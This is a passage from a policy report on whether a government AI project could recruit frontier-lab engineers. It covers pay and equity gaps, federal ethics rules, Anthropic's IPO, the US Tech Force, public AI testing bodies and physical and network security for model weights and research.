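| Total | $7,800,000 | $986,000 | $1,012,400 |

The lab's offer is worth nearly eight times the better government offer. If the lab's shares lost half their value, the engineer would still receive $4.8 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Even with worthless shares, the engineer in this example would earn almost $790,000 more in salary than the government could pay. The federal pension wouldn't narrow the gap, because employees need five years of service to qualify for it.

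The government would need about $6.8 million per engineer over four years to match the lab, or roughly $2 billion for 300 engineers. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argued that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive" for federal budgets, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. LawAI was considering a standing team of security experts for emergencies, for which the cost might well be too high. But a project that spends $41.7 billion a year on computing would spend about $167 billion over the same four years, and the extra pay would add only 1.2 percent. For a project of that size, the pay ceilings are a much bigger obstacle than the cost.

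### What happens to an engineer's shares

The shares someone already owns can also restrict the work they do in government. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take part in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances or those of a spouse or minor child. When the matter involves a specific listed company, officials may still take part if the holdings are worth no more than $15,000, or about 180 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

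A particular matter is one that focuses on specific companies or on a small, identifiable group of them. Choosing which lab gets a contract or deciding whether a company's model is safe to release would almost certainly count, though training a model inside a government laboratory might not. An official can keep the shares and stay out of such decisions (recusal), but in a project built around the frontier labs, that could rule out much of a senior engineer's work.

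The other options are to sell the shares or obtain a waiver. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, waivers that let him work on policy while he kept some related investments. Officials could give engineers similar waivers, but a team that advised on contracts while holding large stakes in the bidders would attract criticism.

A lab could let a departing engineer's unvested equity keep vesting, but the engineer would then still have a stake in the lab and would have to stay out of decisions about it. The lab could instead speed up the vesting before the engineer leaves. If it does so as a special favour to an engineer entering government, and the favour is worth more than $10,000, the engineer must normally stay out of matters involving the lab for two years.

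A lab also cannot make up the difference in salary for most regular federal employees, because 18 U.S.C. § 209 now bars them from taking outside pay for their government work. During both world wars, executives known as "dollar-a-year men" worked for the government for a token wage while their companies went on paying them.

The tax rules are more generous. An official who has to sell assets can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones federal capital gains tax if the official reinvests the proceeds in Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. The official must get the certificate before selling. On a gain of $10 million, the certificate would postpone about $2.4 million in tax. It does not postpone the income tax due when stock units vest or when employees exercise many kinds of stock option.

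Special government employees, whom agencies appoint for no more than 130 days in a year, can't get the certificate. They also have the least reason to sell, since they expect to return to their companies within months. LawAI noted that such short appointments make selling unappealing, and that restrictions after leaving government can interfere with an expert's later work.

### Whether Anthropic's listing frees people to leave

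Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, put the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million each. The average is misleading because the earliest staff own so much. Cameron cited an estimate that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. On those figures, the median employee has only a little over $10 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reports that about 96 percent of the staff are millionaires on paper.

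In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility of a mass departure on the day of the listing. Whether one would happen depends on the difference between a lock-up and vesting.

A lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling their shares for a while after a company goes public. Anthropic's employees, apart from its founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, Fore wrote. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counted 315 million shares that directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell immediately. The lock-up ends for further blocks of shares, including other investors', on December 15 and on three dates in January and early February.

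Most ordinary employees must also sell their shares through trading plans set up at least 60 days in advance, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026). An employee who set up a plan on the day of the listing could not sell until January 18.

Employees can leave and keep their vested shares, which they can sell later, wherever they work. But the lock-up makes it harder to join the government soon, because officials can't resolve a conflict of interest by selling shares they aren't yet allowed to sell. Until they can sell, they would need to stay out of decisions about Anthropic or get a waiver.

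Vesting gives people a much stronger reason to stay. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months. If their first grant vested evenly over four years, someone who left after nine months would lose 81 percent of it. If nothing vested in the first year, as at many startups, they would lose all of it. Much of the wealth in the estimates above may therefore depend on employees staying.

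Staff who joined before 2025, by contrast, have had nearly two years or more to vest shares that they got very cheaply. They include the people who have worked on several generations of models, so the listing gives the most financial freedom to the engineers a government project would most want.

Past listings suggest that some of them will use it. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared American technology companies that went public with others that had filed to do so and then withdrew. Skilled inventors were more likely to leave the companies that had listed, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. To allow for the possibility that weaker companies withdraw, he used stock market swings unrelated to any one company. But the companies he studied were far smaller than Anthropic, and inventors who left generally went to other businesses.

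Before Anthropic's listing, three important members of the team behind Claude Code, its programming tool, left within two weeks, and its head of product joined OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*. Three departures are few for a company of 5,300, but they show that rival labs can still recruit Anthropic's best-known staff.

Huxiu reported that in October 2025 OpenAI let more than 600 current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. Three months later, senior researchers were leaving Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI. The large payout evidently didn't make OpenAI an unattractive place to work, but these returns are little evidence of how many of the sellers later left.

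The share price will affect these decisions too. Cameron reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. According to Huxiu, they fell below the $83 offer price within three trading days, and employees were confident in the company but eager to sell some of their stock. A higher price gives employees with vested shares more money and so more freedom to leave, but it also increases what those with unvested shares would lose by leaving.

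The listing probably keeps most of the staff from leaving for now, but frees a few hundred of the most experienced to go. For someone with $100 million, a government salary of $250,000 is no longer a serious obstacle. The government would still have to give such people a reason to come, and neither a bonus nor extra pay for living at an isolated site would mean much to them.

### Ways round the limits

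Thousands of US weapons scientists already work outside the civil-service pay scale. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore and most of the other national laboratories but hires contractors to run them. The scientists work for the contractors, so neither the General Schedule nor section 208 applies to them, though contracts and laboratory policies impose other conflict-of-interest rules.

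Federal law still limits how much a contractor can charge the government for any one employee's compensation. The limit for 2025 was $671,000, which would come to about $2.7 million over four years, or roughly a third of the lab package in the example. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need, and a contractor can pay more out of its own profits. But most laboratory scientists earn far less than the limit, and a contractor that paid new AI recruits several times as much would have to justify the difference to its existing scientists. Even so, a national laboratory is probably the most practical place for a government to employ elite engineers directly.

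Governments can avoid the pay problem almost completely by contracting with the frontier labs. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Engineers on such contracts even keep vesting their shares.

In return, the government gives up some control. Procurement rules generally stop agencies from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were federal employees, unless Congress has allowed it, and officials must make some decisions themselves. The company can also refuse work, or the government can fall out with it, as happened with Anthropic in February 2026. LawAI recommended adding contract clauses that oblige companies to help in a crisis, and keeping experts on retainer so agencies can call on them immediately. It did not expect contracts to fill every gap. Contracts work well when officials set the requirements and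 a lab does the research, but much less well when the government wants to direct the research day to day.

A lab could instead give an engineer unpaid leave and promise to keep the job open. This would protect the engineer's career but create a conflict of interest, because section 208 treats the interests of an official's outside employer as the official's own. An engineer on leave from OpenAI, for example, could not help the government choose between OpenAI and Google. The engineer would also earn only a federal salary while on leave, and the lab would decide whether that time counted towards vesting.

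Formal secondment is harder still. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profit organisations can lend staff to federal agencies and share the cost, often at salaries above the federal ceiling. LawAI pointed out that the law excludes for-profit companies, so the frontier labs can't use it. Agencies can hire people from the labs as temporary experts or consultants, but those appointees may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but agencies can't share the cost with the person's company. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months.

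The army has tried reserve service. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201 and commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They kept their civilian careers and agreed to serve about 120 hours a year. The army said they would not work on matters that could benefit their companies, but critics objected to giving military rank to executives whose firms sell to the Pentagon.

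Detachment 201 shows that wealthy technologists will serve as military reservists for a few weeks a year, but not that engineers would leave their labs. It could not staff a research project, because a full-time job takes about 1,900 hours a year and filling one post would require 16 reservists working that schedule.

The national AI reserve corps that LawAI proposed would be larger and more specialised. It would recruit experts from companies, universities and elsewhere, vet them in advance, and train them together so the government could call them up in an AI-related crisis. Members would serve for short periods as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. LawAI considered placing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

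Such a corps would suit the emergencies for which LawAI designed it, such as the theft of a model or a cyberattack that uses one. The labs might be reluctant to release their experts during a crisis, when those experts would also be more valuable to them. A research project would need far more of the reservists' time. If each served the full 130 days a year, a project would need about 600 of them to fill 300 full-time posts, out of the 756 people who could be cleared in the earlier worked example.

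## How governments have fared at recruiting AI specialists

No government has tried to hire several hundred elite AI engineers at once. But governments do recruit ordinary software engineers in large numbers, and those hiring drives show how quickly a government can bring technical people in. A few small public bodies have also hired researchers straight from the frontier labs, which gives some idea of who will leave a lab for a government salary.

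### The US Tech Force

The main recent test is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel office, launched in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year for terms of up to two years, mostly to modernise old computer systems and help agencies adopt AI. That would be a large intake by federal standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* noted that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had hired around 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for junior technologists, had only 70 fellows in its 2024 class.

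| 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| January | More than 35,000 people had expressed interest |
| April | OPM offered agencies more than 700 candidates |
| May | Agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom about 10 had started work |
| June | About 60 had started work |
| November | About 500 had started work |

The January figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), the April and May figures from FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), and the later ones from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

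The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had plenty of technology candidates in 2026, but hiring them was slow. Its director, Scott Kupor, had said in January that the big challenge would be supply. On June 2 his memo *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) reported that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available for agencies to hire, a figure that also covers a cybersecurity scholarship scheme. Only about 60 Tech Force recruits were working that month. Most of the delay came after OPM had tested and screened the applicants.

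OPM finds the candidates, but the agencies have to hire them, pay them and check their backgrounds. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that agencies' personnel staff were unsure which of the usual rules applied and were not used to hiring from a shared list. At the end of May, the housing department was only just starting background checks on the people it had picked. The Department of Energy's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that onboarding took too long even after candidates had been found.

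Pete Waterman, who directs the federal programme that approves cloud services, blamed the law that gives military veterans priority in federal hiring. His agency put him on temporary leave after he said so on LinkedIn. In *GSA official put on leave for social media post* (Newhouse, 2026), a workforce expert said that many hiring rules, including that one, had become procedural hurdles because nobody had updated them for decades.

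LawAI had warned of this kind of trouble near the start of the programme. In an older graduate scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, OPM also chose the finalists and left the hiring to agencies. Over the scheme's last ten years, half the finalists on average never got a federal job.

From June to November the Tech Force added roughly 90 people a month. At that pace it will reach 1,000 in spring 2027, instead of September 2026 as it had planned. Anthropic grew by about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

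A government AI project could probably hire faster than this. LawAI pointed out that security clearances can take days instead of months when an agency head or the White House prioritizes a case, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would presumably have the president's attention. It would also need to hire faster, because an elite AI engineer with three other offers probably won't wait six months the way a recent graduate might for a first job.

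The Tech Force provides little evidence about whether such engineers would join the government, because it mostly recruits people at the start of their careers. The first recruit to join OPM had left college the year before. The programme does show that thousands of young technologists will consider a federal job at $150,000 to $200,000, even just after the government has cut its workforce heavily.

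A small part of the programme is more relevant to recruiting elite AI engineers. About 40 companies have agreed to help, and some temporarily lend engineering managers to the government. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were among the first 30 or so to sign up. The managers take unpaid leave, and the Justice Department has approved an arrangement that lets them keep unvested shares, which would matter a great deal to an elite AI engineer. But in May the programme had only about 15 managers in the pipeline. Its director, Kevin Hennecken, expected the first to start in June but did not name that person's employer.

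### The terms of one job

OPM's Tech Force advert *Mission Engineer*, which closes on December 22, 2026, is a good example of what the government asks for. The posts are at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, but other agencies can hire from the same advert.

The jobs are all in Washington and can't be done remotely, though staff may work from home for reasons such as bad weather or a closed office. They pay $143,913 to $187,093, equivalent to grade 14 of the General Schedule, and offer no promotion. Applicants must be US citizens or nationals, pass a drug test and hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. Appointments last up to two years, or four with an extension. Recruits may receive a bonus or reimbursement for relocation costs, but neither is guaranteed.

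Tech Force advertises "top AI and engineering talent", but this work is mostly C++ programming for simulations of missiles, aircraft and radar. An engineer who trains language models would be an odd choice for it, and would have to take a large pay cut and move across the country for a job that might end in two years.

Washington is a big city with many other technical employers, so moving there is much easier than moving to an isolated site. Even so, the terms are strict. If federal managers consider them normal for a junior engineer in the capital, they may not think to offer an elite engineer much more to move to the desert.

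The salary is also high for a government job at this career stage. Digital Corps fellows in Washington start in grade 9, at $86,000. OPM has raised the pay of Tech Force recruits by putting them in grade 14, though a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the usual experience for that grade. This is a sensible way to pay juniors more, but it would not help recruit an engineer with ten years' experience, because the General Schedule has only one grade above 14.

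*OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes a scheme launched in July to recruit hundreds of engineers for the Pentagon with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems.

### The bodies that recruit from frontier labs

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that needs people who know how frontier models work. The British and American bodies test the models, and the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for the companies that make them.

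| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Not public | About 125, not all technical |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for research posts (2025) | Federal pay scales | EU pay scales |
| Offices | London and San Francisco | Washington and San Francisco | Brussels |

The British headcount is the institute's own figure, as reported by AI Directory. The European headcount comes from veda.ng, a personal website, and is only a rough guide.

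The British institute, AISI, has recruited best. It says it set out to work "like a startup in the government". Its technical staff include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who took salaries far below what the labs pay. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked at both companies, joined in 2024. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from within government and is a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

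The British institute's recruits seem to have made it good at its job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of recent models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had discovered and none that the American centre had. The American staff may have found some that the companies did not list, but the gap is still striking given that most of the frontier labs are in the United States.

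Being in London must help the institute recruit, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and DeepMind's researchers can join without moving house. The institute's success therefore shows that some lab researchers will take a large pay cut for public work, but not whether they would also change cities. Also, someone who likes looking for flaws in other people's models may not know how to train one.

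In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its leadership has been unstable since then. Fortune (2025) reported that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when its parent agency also had no permanent head and staff feared layoffs. She later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a new director who had recently worked at Anthropic, then reversed the decision within days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It instead appointed Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, as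 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July.

By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A researcher deciding whether to join would have to guess whether closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, as some people think, or whether politics would affect its findings, as others worry.

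The centre's other difficulty is its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the budget to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to FedScoop.

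NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, updated its *Careers at CAISSI* page on September 30, 2026. The page lists six teams, from cybersecurity to partnerships with companies, none of which was hiring. According to the page, staff must be US citizens and work in person at an office in Washington or downtown San Francisco.

The American centre has an office in San Francisco, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic could join it without moving. Relocation therefore cannot explain why it is so much weaker than the British body. Low funding and constant changes in leadership are more likely reasons, and a government AI project with the same problems would struggle to recruit in any city.

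Less is known about the EU AI Office's recruits. The office pays its specialists on the EU's own scale, and their salaries are exempt from national income tax but still far below frontier-lab pay. They normally have to be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most of the engineers around San Francisco. Unlike either testing body, the office can fine companies. Someone who wants to change how the labs behave might value that power more than a higher salary, but would spend much of their time on legal work.

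### The national laboratories

The US national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, but they already lose staff to the technology industry. No public figures seem to exist for how many AI and supercomputing specialists have left, so the best evidence is what former employees say.

Glenn Lockwood worked at the Energy Department's supercomputing centre in Berkeley, California, before he left for Microsoft. In informal notes on his website, he argues that budget swings make it harder for government laboratories to keep people, and that industry now leads in AI research, computing infrastructure and attracting talented staff. He writes that a 50-megawatt machine sounds big to the government but not to the companies.

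He suggests that the laboratories "give up" on keeping such people and plan for constant turnover, as they already do with junior researchers who come for a few years to work on a new supercomputer and then move to industry. He also recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments with companies, which would let a laboratory share people it cannot afford to employ full time.

Lockwood's is only one engineer's account, and it may be biased because he made the move himself and people tend to think well of their own choices. But it fits the large pay gap, and he knows both employers. His proposal would suit a laboratory whose main work is running machines for other scientists. It would suit a government AI project less well, because the people such a project most needs to keep are those who have led several generations of models. With planned turnover every few years, each person who left would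 also take secrets with them.

Berkeley is across the bay from San Francisco. Like Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory there can hire from the AI companies without asking anyone to move, but its staff can leave for those companies just as easily.

### Why people come in spite of the pay

The people who joined the British institute gave up a lot of money, so they must have wanted something else. One attraction is access to leading models from several companies, which the institute tests before the public can use them. An employee of one lab normally sees only that lab's models, so few other jobs are as good for a researcher who wants to compare models from different companies.

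The institute can also offer researchers influence. Leung is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer found that the institute's work feeds into regulation and reaches other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. A researcher at the institute could help shape the British government's view of a new model, whereas the same person may have little say in what a lab with thousands of employees does.

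Some problems are also hard to work on outside government. The American centre tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and the most sensitive parts of that work depend on classified information. LawAI suggested that the Tech Force would attract better candidates if it included such testing, because technical experts rarely get national security experience outside government.

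A government AI project would offer only some of these attractions. It would offer influence and secret work, and, if it had the largest computers, the chance to build the world's most capable model. But it would offer less variety than a testing body, because an engineer who now builds models at Anthropic would do much the same job for the government, under tighter security.

Shorter hours are a weaker selling point than they sound. Lockwood argues that highly motivated people will work too much wherever they are, and that many large technology companies offer reasonable hours anyway. This seems right for elite AI engineers, many of whom could already afford to stop working.

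Government service can also help a career. Kupor wants companies to show recruits that they will value this experience, and the Tech Force's partners have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs. This matters to engineers early in their careers, but someone who has already led the training of a frontier model doesn't need government experience to get a job.

### What puts people off

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 386,826 people left the federal workforce and only about 122,000 joined it, according to Fortune (2026). Most who left resigned or retired, and about 17,000 lost their jobs in formal layoffs. The tax service lost at least 2,000 technology employees, about a quarter of its technology staff. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, an in-house team that had built software for other agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’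 federal hiring initiative* (2025).

Elizabeth Linos, who studies public management at Harvard, thinks the federal workforce cuts still deter young people. In *'We're begging': DOGE slashed federal workforce to its lowest in 60 years* (Rogelberg, 2026), she said the government was sending contradictory messages about whether it wanted talent. People under 30 make up 7 percent of the civil service, compared with 23 percent of the American workforce.

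Some evidence suggests that the government can still recruit despite the cuts. The 35,000 people who showed interest in the Tech Force did so within weeks of its launch, when the cuts were still recent. Rogelberg also reported that the government hired more than 2,000 air traffic controllers in a year, a record for trainees. However, most controllers in the United States work for the government, so few other employers were competing for them, whereas elite AI engineers have much better alternatives to government work.

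Those engineers also have less to fear from losing a job, since a lab would probably hire them the next week. Their main risk is that the project will end. An engineer who gives up several million dollars in unvested shares to lead a government team cannot get the shares back if a new official cancels the project. The director whom the Commerce Department dropped within days is a warning to anyone at Anthropic considering the same move.

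Computing power also affects recruitment, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, serves scientists across the country with 5,448 chips, about a third as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 training run. A US government AI project would presumably have its own machines, but existing public bodies don't, and their staff notice the lack.

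Limited or delayed access to AI tools can frustrate engineers as much as a shortage of chips. Some top researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, the American centre's annual budget would cover one researcher's use for about 435 working days. Even a tenth of this extreme level of spending would be hard to justify to a federal budget office. Government engineers may also have to wait for security officials to approve a new model, or lose access to one after a political dispute, as federal users of Anthropic's models did in February 2026.

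Some engineers object to military work on principle. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then let the contract lapse. Most of the people who signed evidently stayed, but that may understate how much such objections affect recruitment, because leaving a job takes more resolve than turning one down. An engineer who would put up with a military contract at Google could still refuse to join a project run by the national security agencies.

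Other AI specialists would be more willing to join a national effort if they thought the country was in danger. A government AI project could recruit these people first, but nobody has surveyed them to find out whether enough of them have the right experience.

### Where people who leave the labs go

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought the companies were developing AI irresponsibly (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize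 safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged others to follow.

Coxon's decision shows that money does not keep everyone at AI firms. A person willing to give up Anthropic shares just before the largest stock market listing on record would not be put off by a federal salary. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, although the company later let him keep them.

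Such people do not always go into government. There is no public sign so far that Coxon or Robinson has done so, and Kokotajlo started a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. Two other well-known researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 stayed in the industry: Jan Leike moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Bengio himself runs LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, so a researcher who takes his advice has an option outside both frontier labs and government. Leung and Irving did choose public service, but they went to a body that tests models.

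These are a few prominent cases, and engineers who leave quietly may behave differently. But the reasons people give for leaving should worry anyone planning a government AI project. Coxon told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." A project meant to build superintelligence before China does would be under at least as much pressure as Anthropic, so someone who left a lab because it was moving too fast would have little reason to join.

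The answer might change if the project promised to go slowly, or if it replaced the race between companies with a single effort under public control. The Harrises reported that at least one lab researcher has privately asked for nationalisation. The chief executives of some frontier labs also called for a slowdown in September, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Engineers who agree with them might see a government project as the best way to achieve a slowdown. They would want to know who controlled the project and whether it could stop, which a higher salary would not settle.

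Fear of AI doesn't always make people leave the companies that build it. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Many safety researchers stay because they believe they can do more good inside the company that builds the models. To recruit them, a government would have to persuade them that they could do more good in its own laboratory.

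## Why security planners propose isolated sites, and who would have to work there

The British and American testing bodies let their staff live in cities where the labs already have offices. Planners who want to put a government AI project somewhere remote mainly worry that Chinese intelligence services could try to steal the project's work or sabotage it. A remote site would protect against some of these threats much more than others.

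### What the project would have to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. But the weight files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and copying them over a network takes time.

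Research ideas are much harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, notes that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

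A thief who steals a model's weights gets one finished model, while one who steals an idea can use it to improve every model they build afterwards, but only if they have the necessary chips and engineers. Ideas also lose their value, sometimes within weeks, as rivals discover them independently or find something better.

The data centre also needs protection from sabotage. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured one with former special forces operators, who identified an attack that would cost less than $30,000 and could close the $2 billion facility. The data centre's head of security thought reopening would take at least six months. The weakness was cheap to fix, so the building's design may matter as much as its location. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure data centre may have to continue in a less secure one.

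### What distance can and can't do

Harris and Harris want to build the data centres on undeveloped land in secure areas, "for example in Middle America". Foreign agents would find it harder to watch or infiltrate a site with empty land around it, and an attack would hurt fewer bystanders. Harris and Harris also worry that city records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal details of the building. This is a weaker argument for a remote site, since rural counties keep public records too.

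Harris and Harris give a different reason for moving the researchers. They argue that a foreign service can disguise its eavesdropping as ordinary business in a crowded city, so the project would have to move its research, including work on algorithms, into buildings it could secure. Former special forces and intelligence officers told them that the "most straightforward" solution was to build far from cities. That advice doesn't rule out a shielded and soundproofed building in San Francisco, which might cost more or protect less. Harris and Harris redacted much of their evidence on surveillance, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference would be.

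Distance does not stop hackers who get in through a network or suppliers who tamper with equipment before it arrives. It does little about an employee who has decided to sell secrets, or one whose relatives in China come under pressure. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw spying through people as the most serious threat to research ideas.

A remote site would probably reduce careless talk, because engineers there would rarely run into friends from other labs. But they would still have phones, families and holidays, unless the project restricted those too, as the army did at Los Alamos. Much of the protection planners expect from an isolated site would therefore come from such restrictions, which they could impose to some extent anywhere.

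Aschenbrenner expected both the core researchers and the machines to move. But none of the restrictions he described for the researchers in *Situational Awareness*, such as constant monitoring and work in a SCIF, has to be imposed in a desert.

### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
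|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies carrying out standard operations, of which the most capable can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states carrying out the handful of operations they care about most |

Even SL5 is not a guarantee. RAND defined it as a system that could "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations.

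Nevo told AI Frontiers that a government project would need SL5 only if it was strategic enough that the country had to protect it from a rival's top-priority operations. The article first reported him as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, but the editors corrected this in May 2025. A modest government research programme might therefore manage with SL3 or SL4, while a project to build superintelligence before China would almost certainly need SL5, as Harris and Harris also concluded.

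Reaching that level would take years. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that it would be "really hard", and a security expert who often works with the labs thought they would need at least a year and a half to reach even SL4. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such attackers. He proposed small pilot sites that would run finished models, followed by full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs the national laboratories. Only vetted people who were needed to operate a data centre could enter it, so most researchers would presumably work elsewhere.

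The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to put SL5 into practice. It wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) contains its first draft rules. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't commit their companies to following the rules.

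Under the draft, a lab would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in even more isolated sections of that network, called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Engineers could not write code interactively in an enclave, so they would write it elsewhere, and the lab would test and approve it before running it on the weights.

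The hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set its own limit. For example, if the weights filled 5 terabytes and the limit were one megabit per second, copying the whole model would take about 463 days, while sending a page of text would take about a fortieth of a second. An engineer in another city could therefore put questions to the model and read its answers without being able to steal the model. The limit does little to protect valuable research ideas, because a page of text is long enough to describe one.

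### Daily work in a SCIF

A SCIF usually has no windows. Engineers leave their phones, smartwatches and fitness trackers outside, and the computers inside are not connected to the internet. Under the task force's draft, engineers would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people would have to be in the room at all times. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices, so engineers could not join a video call from their desks.

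They also could not download new papers or open-source code directly. Everything from outside would first go to a separate holding area, where software would check it for hidden attacks and people would review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to detect such attacks reliably.

Elite AI engineers would probably notice these restrictions more than most office workers, because they now do so much of their work through AI agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of their own, the top two of which would ban coding assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier lab could put its own models on the sealed network, but a government project without a partner lab would first have to obtain a good model, or its engineers would have worse tools than in their old jobs.

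Managers would also watch for unusual behaviour. Anne Neuberger, who was chief risk officer at the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began to require two people to approve risky tasks, and monitored staff for signs of malicious intent. Harris and Harris would go further and have staff hand over their personal phones and laptops for inspection.

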